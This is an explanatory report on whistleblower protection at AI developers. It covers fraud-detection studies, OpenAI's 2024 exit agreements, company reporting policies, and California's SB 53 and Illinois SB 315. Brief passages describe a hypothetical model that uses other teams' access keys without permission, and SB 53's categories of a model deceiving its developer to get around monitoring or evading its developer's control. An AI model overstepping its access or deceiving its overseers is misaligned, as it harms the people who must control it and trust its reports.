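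Dyck and colleagues then set aside the cases that the companies' internal governance had exposed, which left 152. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group. Industry regulators and the media exposed 13% each, auditors about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, only 7%. Dyck and colleagues think employees do well partly because employees come across the evidence in their ordinary work, while outsiders have to search for it.

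In 82% of the cases where a named employee exposed a fraud, that person alleged that they were fired, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. In 45% of the cases exposed by an employee, the employee did not come forward by name. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with around 15% of those who had audited a fraudulent company without exposing it. Assessors whom an AI developer lets in voluntarily may face the same pressure, because the developer can decline to invite them back.

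In an AI company too, fear of punishment reduces false alarms but makes missed dangers more likely. Suppose it silences nine out of ten employees who believe a model is dangerous. With 200 employees, the chance of a mistaken report on a safe model falls from 87% to about 18%, but the chance that nobody reports a dangerous one rises from almost nothing to about 13%.

Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to expose fraud. In health care, where an employee who exposes fraud against the government can often claim 15% to 30% of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. An earlier draft with the same title (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) found that such rewards did not increase frivolous suits. The later version found no evidence that the protection Congress gave corporate whistleblowers in 2002 changed how often employees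 exposed fraud.

This is fairly good evidence that employees notice things that official monitors miss, and the study may even undercount employees, since some may have tipped off journalists in secret. It is weaker evidence about how far to trust a single employee. The sample contains only frauds that came to light and leaves out suits that looked frivolous, so it can't show how often insiders raise false alarms. Almost all the cases were settled without a court deciding whether fraud had occurred. The evaluator is also making a prediction, whereas someone who finds false accounts has found a wrong that has already happened.

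### Letting individuals report and a body decide

Employees are better placed to notice a danger, and an informed board is less likely to overreact to one. A company can use both strengths by letting any employee report a concern, even on weak evidence, and having the board or a similar body decide whether to halt a deployment. Beza similarly advised private citizens to press the magistrates to act.

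A mistaken report usually does less harm than a mistaken halt. If the evaluator mistakenly warns the directors, they lose a few hours and the launch goes ahead. If she mistakenly halts the launch, the company can't use a safe model until the halt ends, and a less careful rival may gain. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is milder when people can undo the act. A confidential report is easy to set aside, but nobody can take test logs back from a newspaper. It is therefore reasonable to ask for more evidence as the audience widens from the board to a regulator to the public, though the statutes set their own standards for what the insider must believe.

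With the earlier numbers, a safe model has an 87% chance of attracting at least one mistaken report, but a board that examines the evidence will wrongly halt it only about 3% of the time. A dangerous model will almost certainly attract a report. If each director then has an 80% chance of judging correctly, a majority will halt the model in about 97% of cases. If the report only raises each director's chance of recognising the danger from 30% to 40%, the majority will still miss it about 71% of the time. Most of the benefit therefore depends on whether the directors get the logs, enough time to study them, and someone who can explain them.

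Jing (2024), in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, discusses a theory by the philosophers Ceva and Bocchiola that supports this arrangement. They see whistleblowing as a way for an organisation to correct itself, so an employee who reports a wrong is often just doing her job. Jing objects that this works only in organisations that are already fairly open. Directors who want the launch as much as the chief executive does may ignore the report, and then the employee needs to report to someone outside the company. In 2018, Christopher Wylie told the press how the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook profiles. He risked liability for breaking his confidentiality agreements, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, and his disclosure led to a series of federal inquiries.

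A board may also answer too late. A company could pause the launch automatically whenever somebody reports a concern, but with 200 employees this would delay 87% of safe models. If it paused only when five employees independently reported the same concern, then on the same assumptions it would delay about 5% of safe models and miss fewer than one dangerous model in 100,000. But in the evaluator's case only about four people have seen the logs, so five could not report the concern unless the company let her show the logs to more colleagues.

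## OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024 and the reporting policies that followed

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, published the terms on 17 May. In the passage that Willison (2024) quotes, she describes a lifetime ban that also forbade former employees to acknowledge it existed. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out that the ban would have covered criticism based on facts that were already public.

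### How one refusal exposed the terms

Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for two years, mostly on forecasting for its governance and safety teams. He resigned in April 2024 because he thought the company was neglecting safety in its hurry to build more capable models. He refused to sign the exit agreement, which he confirmed on 11 May in a comment on the forum LessWrong. The equity he risked by refusing made up about 85% of his family's net worth, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who report concerns about AI. News outlets put its value at $1.7 million to $2 million.

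Kokotajlo did not sign the exit agreement because he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI later, though he had no particular disclosure in mind. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, but he could tell people about the exit agreement, which those who had signed it could not do.

AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed. If each of 500 people had an independent 1% chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refused would be 0.99^500, or less than 1%. Since the terms stayed secret for years, either the real chance of refusing was much lower or those who refused kept quiet. Piper's report appeared six days after Kokotajlo's comment and referred to it, though she has not confirmed that the comment prompted her investigation.

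### Why vested shares made the clause effective

OpenAI's exit papers threatened vested shares, so the threat still applied after people left the company. The risk of losing unvested shares deters only current employees. Business Insider explains that equity often makes up most of a technology worker's pay, and that people accept lower salaries in the hope of a large gain later. Taking back vested equity is therefore much like reclaiming wages. A California employment lawyer told Vox that the threat was "egregious and unusual".

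Suppose a former researcher holds $2 million in vested shares and thinks there is a 5% chance that the company would cancel them if she criticised it. Her expected loss from one critical article is $100,000, and the deterrent is stronger if the shares are most of what she owns. The company pays nothing for her silence, because it offers her only what she has already earned. Departing staff also had only 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their vested units, according to a termination letter that Vox obtained and the blogger Hasnain quotes.

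Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 18 May that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his post. His claim may well be true, but a company doesn't have to carry out such a threat if nearly everyone signs and stays silent.

Altman also wrote that he had not known about the provision. Piper then published company documents that cast doubt on this, including incorporation papers from April 2023 with his signature, which shows that he had a chance to read the terms but not that he did. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, signed the 60-day letter. He told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. In a court declaration that Fortune (2025) reported, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its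 rival Anthropic, accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew.

### What OpenAI withdrew

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed the exit agreement, so Kokotajlo seems to have kept his shares. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it released most of them from the promise not to criticise it, except those to whom it had made the same promise in return. It also promised to drop these clauses from its standard exit papers.

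The separate confidentiality agreements stayed in force. The law did not change, so another developer could still have offered its staff the same terms. Anthropic's standard severance agreements had also included non-disparagement terms. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing these terms since 1 June, would not enforce the old ones, and would let people who had signed them say so.

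Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee, later described the threat to their equity. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) told California's governor that employees will be the first to know if their company is doing something seriously unsafe. They wanted state law to protect these employees because they no longer trusted OpenAI to do so voluntarily.

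### The right to warn and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, but only one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, was a current employee. The four current OpenAI employees all signed anonymously.

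The signatories argued that without effective government oversight, insiders are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public", in a passage that Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* quotes. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
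2. To provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support open criticism, including in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth proposal would let an employee publish test logs as a last resort. It resembles De George's rule that people should exhaust internal channels first, but it would also stop a company that ignored its staff from punishing them for going public.

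OpenAI had already dropped its old exit terms, which met much of the first commitment. Its spokesperson responded to the letter by pointing to an anonymous hotline and the board's new safety and security committee. The hotline only partly met the second commitment, because reports went to company staff rather than to a regulator or an independent organisation.

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's agreements illegally prevented employees from warning regulators. An SEC rule prohibits hindering anyone from reporting a possible securities law violation to the commission's staff, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The agreements appeared to require staff to ask OpenAI's permission before warning regulators, according to Transformer, while OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar such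 disclosures.

Five senators wrote to Altman that month, asking him to confirm that OpenAI would remove any terms that could penalise employees for raising concerns. In August Senator Chuck Grassley asked OpenAI about any SEC investigation and how many employees had requested permission to speak to federal authorities. Neither the SEC nor OpenAI has announced an outcome, so it is unclear whether the old terms broke the rule.

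### OpenAI's policy in 2024 and 2026

OpenAI first published its reporting policy in October 2024. The document is marked "v.10.2024" (OpenAI, 2024), and Transformer also gives October. AIWI's case study gives both April and October 2024, probably because of the anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, which OpenAI (2026) dates to April 2024. When OpenAI published the policy, it noted that it had long had the policy internally. In January 2026 it replaced this three-page document with a 13-page one (OpenAI, 2026).

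| | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Officers, employees and extended workers | Employees, agents, interns, extended workers and anyone else providing services |
| What they may report | Violations of law or company policy, including on AI safety | The same, plus any good-faith concern that a model could cause harm |
| Who receives a safety concern | A manager, HR, Legal or the Integrity Line | The Compliance team, directly or through the Integrity Line, if ordinary discussion does not settle it |
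| Who reviews it | Investigators for misconduct; the responsible team for decisions about launches | Compliance, with subject experts |
| Whether the board hears | Its Audit Committee, for certain kinds of misconduct | Its Safety and Security Committee, where appropriate |
| What OpenAI promises | No retaliation, even if the concern proves unfounded | No retaliation if the person reasonably believed that the concern needed attention |

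If the evaluator who found nine bad runs out of 150 had worked at OpenAI, her objection to the launch would probably have counted as a concern about a business decision under the 2024 policy. OpenAI would then have referred it to the team in charge of that decision, which had just overruled her.

Under the 2026 policy, her concern goes to Compliance, which mainly checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If her manager had the authority to approve the model and had read the logs, Compliance could close the matter without deciding which of them was right. The process does not delay the launch, and OpenAI says it is not a formal investigation. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30 days, but it sets no such deadlines for safety concerns.

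OpenAI now also forbids retaliation against anyone who refuses to take part in misconduct, which includes breaking the law and intentionally violating the company's AI policies. If her manager knowingly skipped a test that those policies required, the evaluator could refuse to prepare the model and claim this protection. If he had only misjudged the risk, she would be protected if she raised the concern, but not clearly if she refused the work.

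OpenAI's rules on reporting outside the company are more generous. Staff may go to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling OpenAI first. This addresses the main allegation in the SEC complaint. The policy also directs staff to the California Attorney General's hotline for potentially catastrophic safety problems. But it lists unauthorised leaks to the media as misconduct, so OpenAI has not accepted the fourth commitment in the Right to Warn letter, apart from a few exceptions for staff in the EU.

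AIWI had reviewed the 2024 policy and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version addressed eight of them at least partly, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it had already begun the revision. AIWI also warned that an internal policy creates enforceable rights only if it does so explicitly, and that the at-will terms in American employment contracts usually preserve management's discretion. The new policy was nine months old when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

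### Anthropic's narrower policy and the companies without one

Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). By late January 2026 it had published its RSP Noncompliance and Anti-Retaliation Policy. The RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, is a set of rules Anthropic wrote for itself on testing models and the safeguards they need.

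Anthropic's reporting policy is for its employees and directors, and it covers only suspected breaches of the RSP. The evaluator would therefore have to argue that the launch breaks the RSP, whereas at OpenAI she would need only a good-faith concern that the model could cause harm. AIWI notes that Anthropic has not published its policies on other kinds of misconduct. Anthropic lists three channels for employees' general safety concerns, but it has not published the rules that govern them.

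In the October 2024 version of its RSP, Anthropic promised to let staff report breaches anonymously to the responsible scaling officer, the executive in charge of applying the policy, and to protect them from retaliation. The officer would investigate and update the board on serious cases. Reports about the officer's conduct would go to one or more directors. This promise is firmer than OpenAI's, under which Compliance decides whether the board should hear of a report, and the difference matters most when a report is about the person who would normally receive it.

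No other large developer appears to publish a full policy. AIWI's *AI Companies* page counts only OpenAI as having made its policy public. It lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral as disclosing only that they have one, although Anthropic has published its policy on breaches of the RSP. None of the six companies publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to them. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% published such statistics.

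Meta and Alphabet did not answer Transformer's questions about publishing a reporting policy. Karl Koch, the founder of AIWI, told Transformer that an AI company had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish these policies. He declined to name the company.

Companies also differ in whether they state that contracts cannot silence people about safety. The Future of Life Institute's safety index gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 on this point, and OpenAI and Google 7 each. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored 0 because they had disclosed no such protection. The scores measure only what companies have said publicly, so a company with a good private policy could score badly.

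### Whether a company's lawyers should receive the concern

The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group that AIWI quotes, generally advises people to avoid internal channels, especially if the company's lawyers handle the reports. Those lawyers have to act in the company's interest and don't have to pass a complaint on to the government. If an employee later sues for retaliation, the company may also claim attorney-client privilege, which lets it withhold confidential discussions with its lawyers. That could make it harder for the employee to show why the company dismissed her.

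Reporting a concern to the company's lawyers can still be useful. If they learn of a serious breach of law that is likely to harm the company, professional rules generally require them to take it to higher authority within the company, up to the board if necessary. But a dangerous launch that breaks no law might not trigger this duty.

OpenAI argues for keeping concerns inside the company on grounds of confidentiality. It distinguishes raising a concern from revealing a trade secret, and says secrecy matters more because its technology has implications for American national security. The argument is serious because test logs might show a rival how to copy a model or an attacker how to misuse it. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have also used the trade-secret argument when lobbying against laws with whistleblower protections. OpenAI adds that safety concerns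 often need a lot of context, so the people working on a model are usually the best people to discuss them.

These are good reasons to be careful about who outside the company sees the logs, but they do not justify letting its lawyers control a complaint. A director, or an ombudsman with a duty of confidentiality, could receive the same logs with no greater risk of a leak. The Right to Warn signatories accepted that companies should be able to protect trade secrets, so the two sides disagree less about secrecy than about who should receive a report.

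The 2026 policy puts Compliance in charge, which partly addresses the criticism Transformer had made a month earlier. However, it does not say how independent Compliance is of the lawyers or the executives. It also gives an employee who disagrees with the outcome no appeal and no direct route to the board's safety committee. OpenAI could fix these problems without sending any more information outside the company.

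### Evidence on internal channels

The largest study of internal channels covers ordinary companies. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded American firms. The data came from NAVEX Global, which runs reporting hotlines for companies. NAVEX withheld the names and the text of the reports from the researchers to protect confidentiality.

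Human resources issues, such as harassment and discrimination, accounted for 54.9% of the reports. Another 15.7% concerned business integrity, 11.8% misuse of company assets, 8.1% workplace safety and 0.7% accounting. NAVEX had not classified the rest. Firms that received more reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. Stubben and Welch suggest that reports let managers deal with problems before they become expensive.

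CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), a summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in the use of an internal reporting system was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less in settlements. The study found no sign that heavier use of internal systems led to more reports to regulators, which should reassure executives who fear that a hotline will encourage people to report outside the company.

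These are associations, which could arise because well-run firms promote their hotlines more and also get sued less. In the earlier version of the study, companies with weaker corporate governance used their systems less, which fits this explanation. The study also provides little evidence about disputed launches, because most of the reports concerned the treatment of staff.

Employees who report internally can face retaliation. AIWI cites research finding that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This does not show that reporting internally is riskier than reporting outside the company, because most people start internally. About three quarters of those who received awards from the SEC's whistleblower programme had first raised the matter at work, according to the commission's 2021 report. To compare the risks, researchers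 would also need to count the people who reported each way without retaliation.

The US Supreme Court has ruled that the anti-retaliation provisions of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, do not protect someone who reports only inside the company. An employee with evidence that her company has misled investors could therefore lack that protection if she takes the evidence only to Compliance, though other laws may still protect her.

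There is little evidence from AI companies themselves. AIWI reviewed six cases with named whistleblowers and found that the whistleblowers in all six had tried internal channels before going outside the company. But concerns that a company resolves quietly rarely become public, so these six cases cannot show how often internal channels succeed.

AIWI also interviewed current and former employees and contractors at frontier developers and concluded that a large share did not know about or understand their company's reporting system, but it did not say how many people it interviewed. One respondent to its anonymous survey of insiders expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". OpenAI's 2026 definition of retaliation covers some subtle penalties, such as isolating someone, but it excludes "honest feedback or performance management". An employee may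 find it hard to prove which she has received.

In 2026 AIWI opened a larger anonymous survey, developed with Coventry University, for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns people have, what stops them from speaking and which channels they would use. To keep out impostors, AIWI includes questions that only someone inside these companies should be able to answer. It plans to publish a report, which could give a better idea of how many staff trust their company's channel. Even a large sample might not be representative, because the survey may attract people with a grievance and deter those most afraid of retaliation.

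## California's SB 53 and the other American laws and bills

The general protection for AI staff in California is section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which applies to every industry and which a company cannot rewrite as it can its own reporting policy. The section (text on FindLaw) forbids an employer to punish an employee for disclosing what she has reasonable cause to believe is a breach of a law or regulation. She may tell a government agency, someone with authority over her, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. She is protected even if making such disclosures is part of her job, which matters for safety evaluators because they are employed to find and report problems.

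For AI, the section's main weakness is that it covers only reports about a breach of law, so it does not protect an employee who reports a dangerous but lawful launch. It also does not stop an employer from acting against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets, and a company could argue that test logs are trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act helps a little because it shields people who confidentially report to a government official, but it too covers only reports of suspected breaches of law.

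### How SB 53 makes a safety policy binding

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, gives AI employees more to report. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

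A large frontier developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks or its compliance. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger.

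These duties partly close the gap that Bommasani and colleagues identified, where a company could ignore its own safety policy without breaking any law. A large frontier developer that departs from its published framework now violates a California statute, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports it, even one who does not work on safety. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the AI law research group LawAI, counts this among the law's main achievements.

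The evaluator with nine bad runs out of 150 could use this route if her company's framework were specific enough. The framework has to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before using a model extensively internally. If it commits the company to completing certain tests by then, and her manager skips them, she can report a breach of law. If it leaves the decision to the manager's judgement, she probably can't, because the framework allows him to skip them. Staff at a company with a vague framework therefore have less to report.

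### Who counts as a covered employee

SB 53 also lets some employees report a danger even when the company has broken no law. The Labor Code provisions, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), give this right only to a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

There are four types of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that causes injury or property damage, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth, which doesn't require anyone to be hurt, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

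The evaluator almost certainly qualifies, but the boundary is unclear and a court may have to decide it. LawAI points out that anyone working on information security is in some sense responsible for the risk of unauthorised access, so a broad reading could cover much of a company's staff. A narrow reading might cover only safety team members who work on catastrophic risk.

Companies have to decide which employees they consider covered before then, because they must tell covered employees about their rights, either through a permanent workplace notice or a written notice every year. An employee who has received a personal notice has fairly good evidence that the company considers her covered. An employee who has received nothing might not be covered, or the company might have read the definition too narrowly.

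### How large the danger must be

A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk". That term has several parts:

- The risk must be foreseeable and material.
- The company's development, storage, use or deployment of a model must contribute materially to the harm.
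- The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property. A fall in the value of shares does not count.
- The harm must arise from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model must give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or carry out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

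The definition includes use as well as deployment, so it covers a model that never leaves the company. A danger to 50 people does not meet the definition, nor does a danger to hundreds if they would be hurt in separate incidents. LawAI reads the definition as excluding the risk of a cyberattack that a criminal directs a model to carry out, however large the attack, because a human is in charge. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information already available in similar form from other sources.

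Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, calls the threshold arbitrary and hard to prove, and thinks that requiring more than a good-faith concern departs from standard whistleblower law. On the second point, LawAI seems right that "reasonable cause to believe" is the ordinary Californian test and fairly friendly to employees, who don't have to prove that a catastrophe will happen or even that it is likely. But the size of the threshold is a problem, because few people can estimate whether a new kind of failure would injure 20 people or 200.

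The evaluator's model uses other teams' access keys without permission, which might be an early sign of a system that evades control. But to meet the threshold, she would have to explain how this behaviour could lead to a billion-dollar loss or mass injury. Nine logs from a test environment may not give her reasonable cause to believe it could.

### Two people with the same fear

Suppose a biosecurity researcher at a large frontier developer finds that simple rewording of a request gets a released model to give expert-level help with spreading a pathogen. The company has followed its framework and described the risk honestly, so it has broken no law. Executives think an attacker would lack the laboratory skills to use the advice.

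The researcher is a covered employee because her job is to assess this kind of risk. Her fear concerns one of the listed types of incident, an outbreak could easily harm more than 50 people, and her test results give her reasonable cause. She can take the results to the Attorney General, and she can sue if the company dismisses her for it. The company could probably best defend itself by arguing that the same advice is in published textbooks, which would take it outside the definition.

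A sales engineer at the same company discovers the same weakness while demonstrating the model to a customer. If he writes to the Attorney General, as the researcher did, and loses his job, SB 53's rule on catastrophic risk does not cover him because, although he is an employee, his work does not include assessing risk. Section 1102.5 does not help him either, because nobody has broken the law.

If the company has publicly claimed that its safeguards reliably block such requests, he may have reasonable cause to believe the claim is materially misleading, and SB 53 would protect him for reporting that breach. He could also tell the researcher and leave the report to her, though the law would not protect him for that conversation either.

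A freelance contractor hired to attack the model's safeguards would have less protection than the sales engineer. LawAI notes that neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 extends to contractors, although companies often use contractors for this work. A court might still treat someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract as an employee. Section 1102.5 also counts certain "client employers" as employers, so a worker supplied by a staffing agency may have a claim against the AI company if it punishes them for reporting a legal breach.

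### Where a covered employee can take a concern

SB 53 lists four recipients of an employee's report: the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee who can investigate, discover or correct the problem. The covered employee can go to the government without first trying internal channels, a step De George would have required before she went public. She may use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline.

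Journalists and the public are not on the list. Members of Congress may not be either, because the law does not define "federal authority". The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports, is also not on the list, but an employee can report a breach of law to it under section 1102.5 because it is a government agency. The board of directors is not named either, so an employee who wrote to the directors would have to argue that they have authority over her, which is probably true but not certain.

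A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop a covered employee from making these disclosures. An exit agreement like OpenAI's old one therefore could not block a report to the Attorney General, but a company could still buy a promise never to criticise it in public.

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the person who reported every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share all reports, including those an executive considers minor, and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report.

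The schedule works better for a slow problem than for an imminent launch. If the evaluator's company plans to use the model next week, her first update could arrive three weeks after the launch, and the directors might not hear of her report until almost three months after the launch. SB 53 does not pause the launch in the meantime.

Anonymity may not protect her much either. About four people have seen the logs, so her manager could easily guess who reported them, and LawAI notes that the law does not explicitly stop a company from trying to find out. The law also allows the company's lawyers to run the process, an arrangement that critics of OpenAI's channel objected to.

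### Good faith and reasonable cause

SB 53 lets a covered employee use the anonymous channel if she has a good-faith belief, meaning a sincere one, that the company's activities present the danger. It protects her from retaliation only if she meets the stricter standard of reasonable cause, meaning that a sensible person with the same information could believe it too.

Suppose a covered employee reads one strange line in a log and sincerely concludes that a model is hiding its ability to design weapons. Her colleagues would have told her, if she had asked, that the line was a formatting error. She may still use the channel. But if the company works out who she is and demotes her, LawAI thinks she has no claim under SB 53's rule against retaliation, because her belief was honest but not reasonable.

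This difference could discourage the early, uncertain reports that an internal channel is best suited to handle. The legislature could have protected any good-faith internal report and kept the stricter test for disclosures to the government.

### Proving retaliation and recovering something for it

An employee who sues has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the penalty (the "preponderance of the evidence" standard). The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have imposed the penalty anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

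If a company dismisses a researcher a month after her report and cites missed deadlines, she might produce an email in which her manager complains about the report. That email may be enough for the first step even if the deadlines mattered more. To win, the company would then need strong evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, for example that it had dismissed others for missing similar deadlines. A case like that of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 could depend on this second step. The California Supreme Court confirmed in 2022 that claims under section 1102.5 follow the Labor Code's own framework, as Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022) explains. Covered employees therefore have much the same advantage as other Californian whistleblowers.

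A covered employee can also ask for a temporary court order before trial. The judge must consider whether denying the order would deter other covered employees from using their rights, and an order that is granted stays in force during an appeal. The order might keep her in her job, but it addresses the retaliation and does not delay the model's deployment. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her legal fees.

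Compensation is less certain. An employee punished for reporting a breach of law can recover damages under section 1102.5, which for AI staff might include lost equity. Luskin objects that SB 53 does not specify damages, back pay or the return of lost benefits. This gap could hurt the biosecurity researcher most, because the danger she reported involved no breach of law and she cannot rely on section 1102.5. LawAI assumes that she could still claim damages. SB 53's remedies add to those in other laws, but a court would have to decide which of them she could claim. Her employment contract may also require private arbitration, which SB 53 allows.

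Section 1102.5 caps the civil penalty at $10,000 per employee for each violation and awards it to the employee. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold takes in that much in less than 11 minutes. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million when a large developer makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its framework, but not for retaliation. LawAI concludes that the $10,000 penalty will not deter a large developer, though a lawsuit for damages might.

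### Why the law protects so few people

In its findings, the legislature explained why SB 53 covers only frontier developers. It wanted to alert the public to risks from the most advanced systems while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier, and it accepted that these companies might need further legislation later. The findings contain no reason for covering only some of a frontier developer's employees.

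LawAI suggests one reason to limit whistleblower protection to employees responsible for handling safety incidents. They are probably the best placed to judge a risk, so their reports should be better informed. A legislature might also worry that thousands of employees could send the Attorney General sensitive material about systems they do not understand.

These are weak reasons for leaving the others unprotected from dismissal. A mistaken report to the Attorney General does not stop a launch. The reasonable-cause test already excludes baseless fears, and SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, which reduces the risk of a leak. Luskin would protect people regardless of their role. She lists contractors, consultants and external auditors among the well-qualified people the law leaves out. The European Union already protects contractors who report breaches of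 its AI rules.

Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that the law relies too heavily on individuals, because a developer does not have to report a specific danger from a released model until harm has occurred, while an employee who reports one may lose her career. The deception category is an exception, since a company must report that before anyone is hurt. Their criticism still applies to the biosecurity researcher, whose company has no duty to tell the state what she found.

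According to Ganz and Koch, legislators removed protection for outside evaluators from the bill at the last minute. A developer can therefore use a confidentiality agreement to stop an assessor such as METR from taking an ignored concern to a regulator. Assessors don't own the company's shares and can often judge a model well, so it is hard to justify excluding them by arguing that only well-informed people should report.

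A report also needs a recipient who can understand it and act on it. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene where no law has been broken, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Ganz and Koch cite an AIWI survey, without giving the number of respondents, in which every respondent from a frontier developer had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. They also report that the Attorney General's office was hiring an AI expert. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of covered employees' reports, which should show whether anyone is using the law.

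### Illinois and Connecticut

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, copies most of SB 53's whistleblower rules. It uses almost the same definition of a covered employee, the same thresholds, and the same anonymous channel with monthly and quarterly updates. SB 53 already requires this channel, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents it as an improvement on California's law. Illinois does add its emergency management agency to the list of recipients.

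The whistleblower protections in the Illinois Act begin on 1 January 2027, because the Act takes effect then and sets no later date for them. Davis Wright Tremaine reaches the same conclusion. The duties to publish a framework and undergo an outside audit begin a year later, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains. During 2027, an employee in Illinois could therefore report a catastrophic risk or a misleading statement, but not a breach of a framework that the state does not yet require. Other law firms describe the starting date differently. Wilson Sonsini (2026) dates most provisions to 1 January 2027, whereas MS Law Group, writing in *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026) before the governor signed the bill, expected most operational requirements to begin by 2028.

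The date matters less because Illinois already had a broader law. Its general Whistleblower Act protects any employee who tells a government agency, a supervisor or a board member about a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. The employee needs only a good-faith belief that the danger exists, and the Act sets no minimum number of people at risk. If they had worked in Chicago, the Act would have protected both the sales engineer and the employee who misread the log, provided she was sincere.

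SB 315 mainly adds the anonymous channel, the notices and the ban on restrictive contracts. It has no rule on the burden of proof, its list of penalties omits retaliation, and it gives employees no right to sue. However, it amends the Whistleblower Act to protect good-faith reports that a company has violated SB 315, and employees can sue under that Act.

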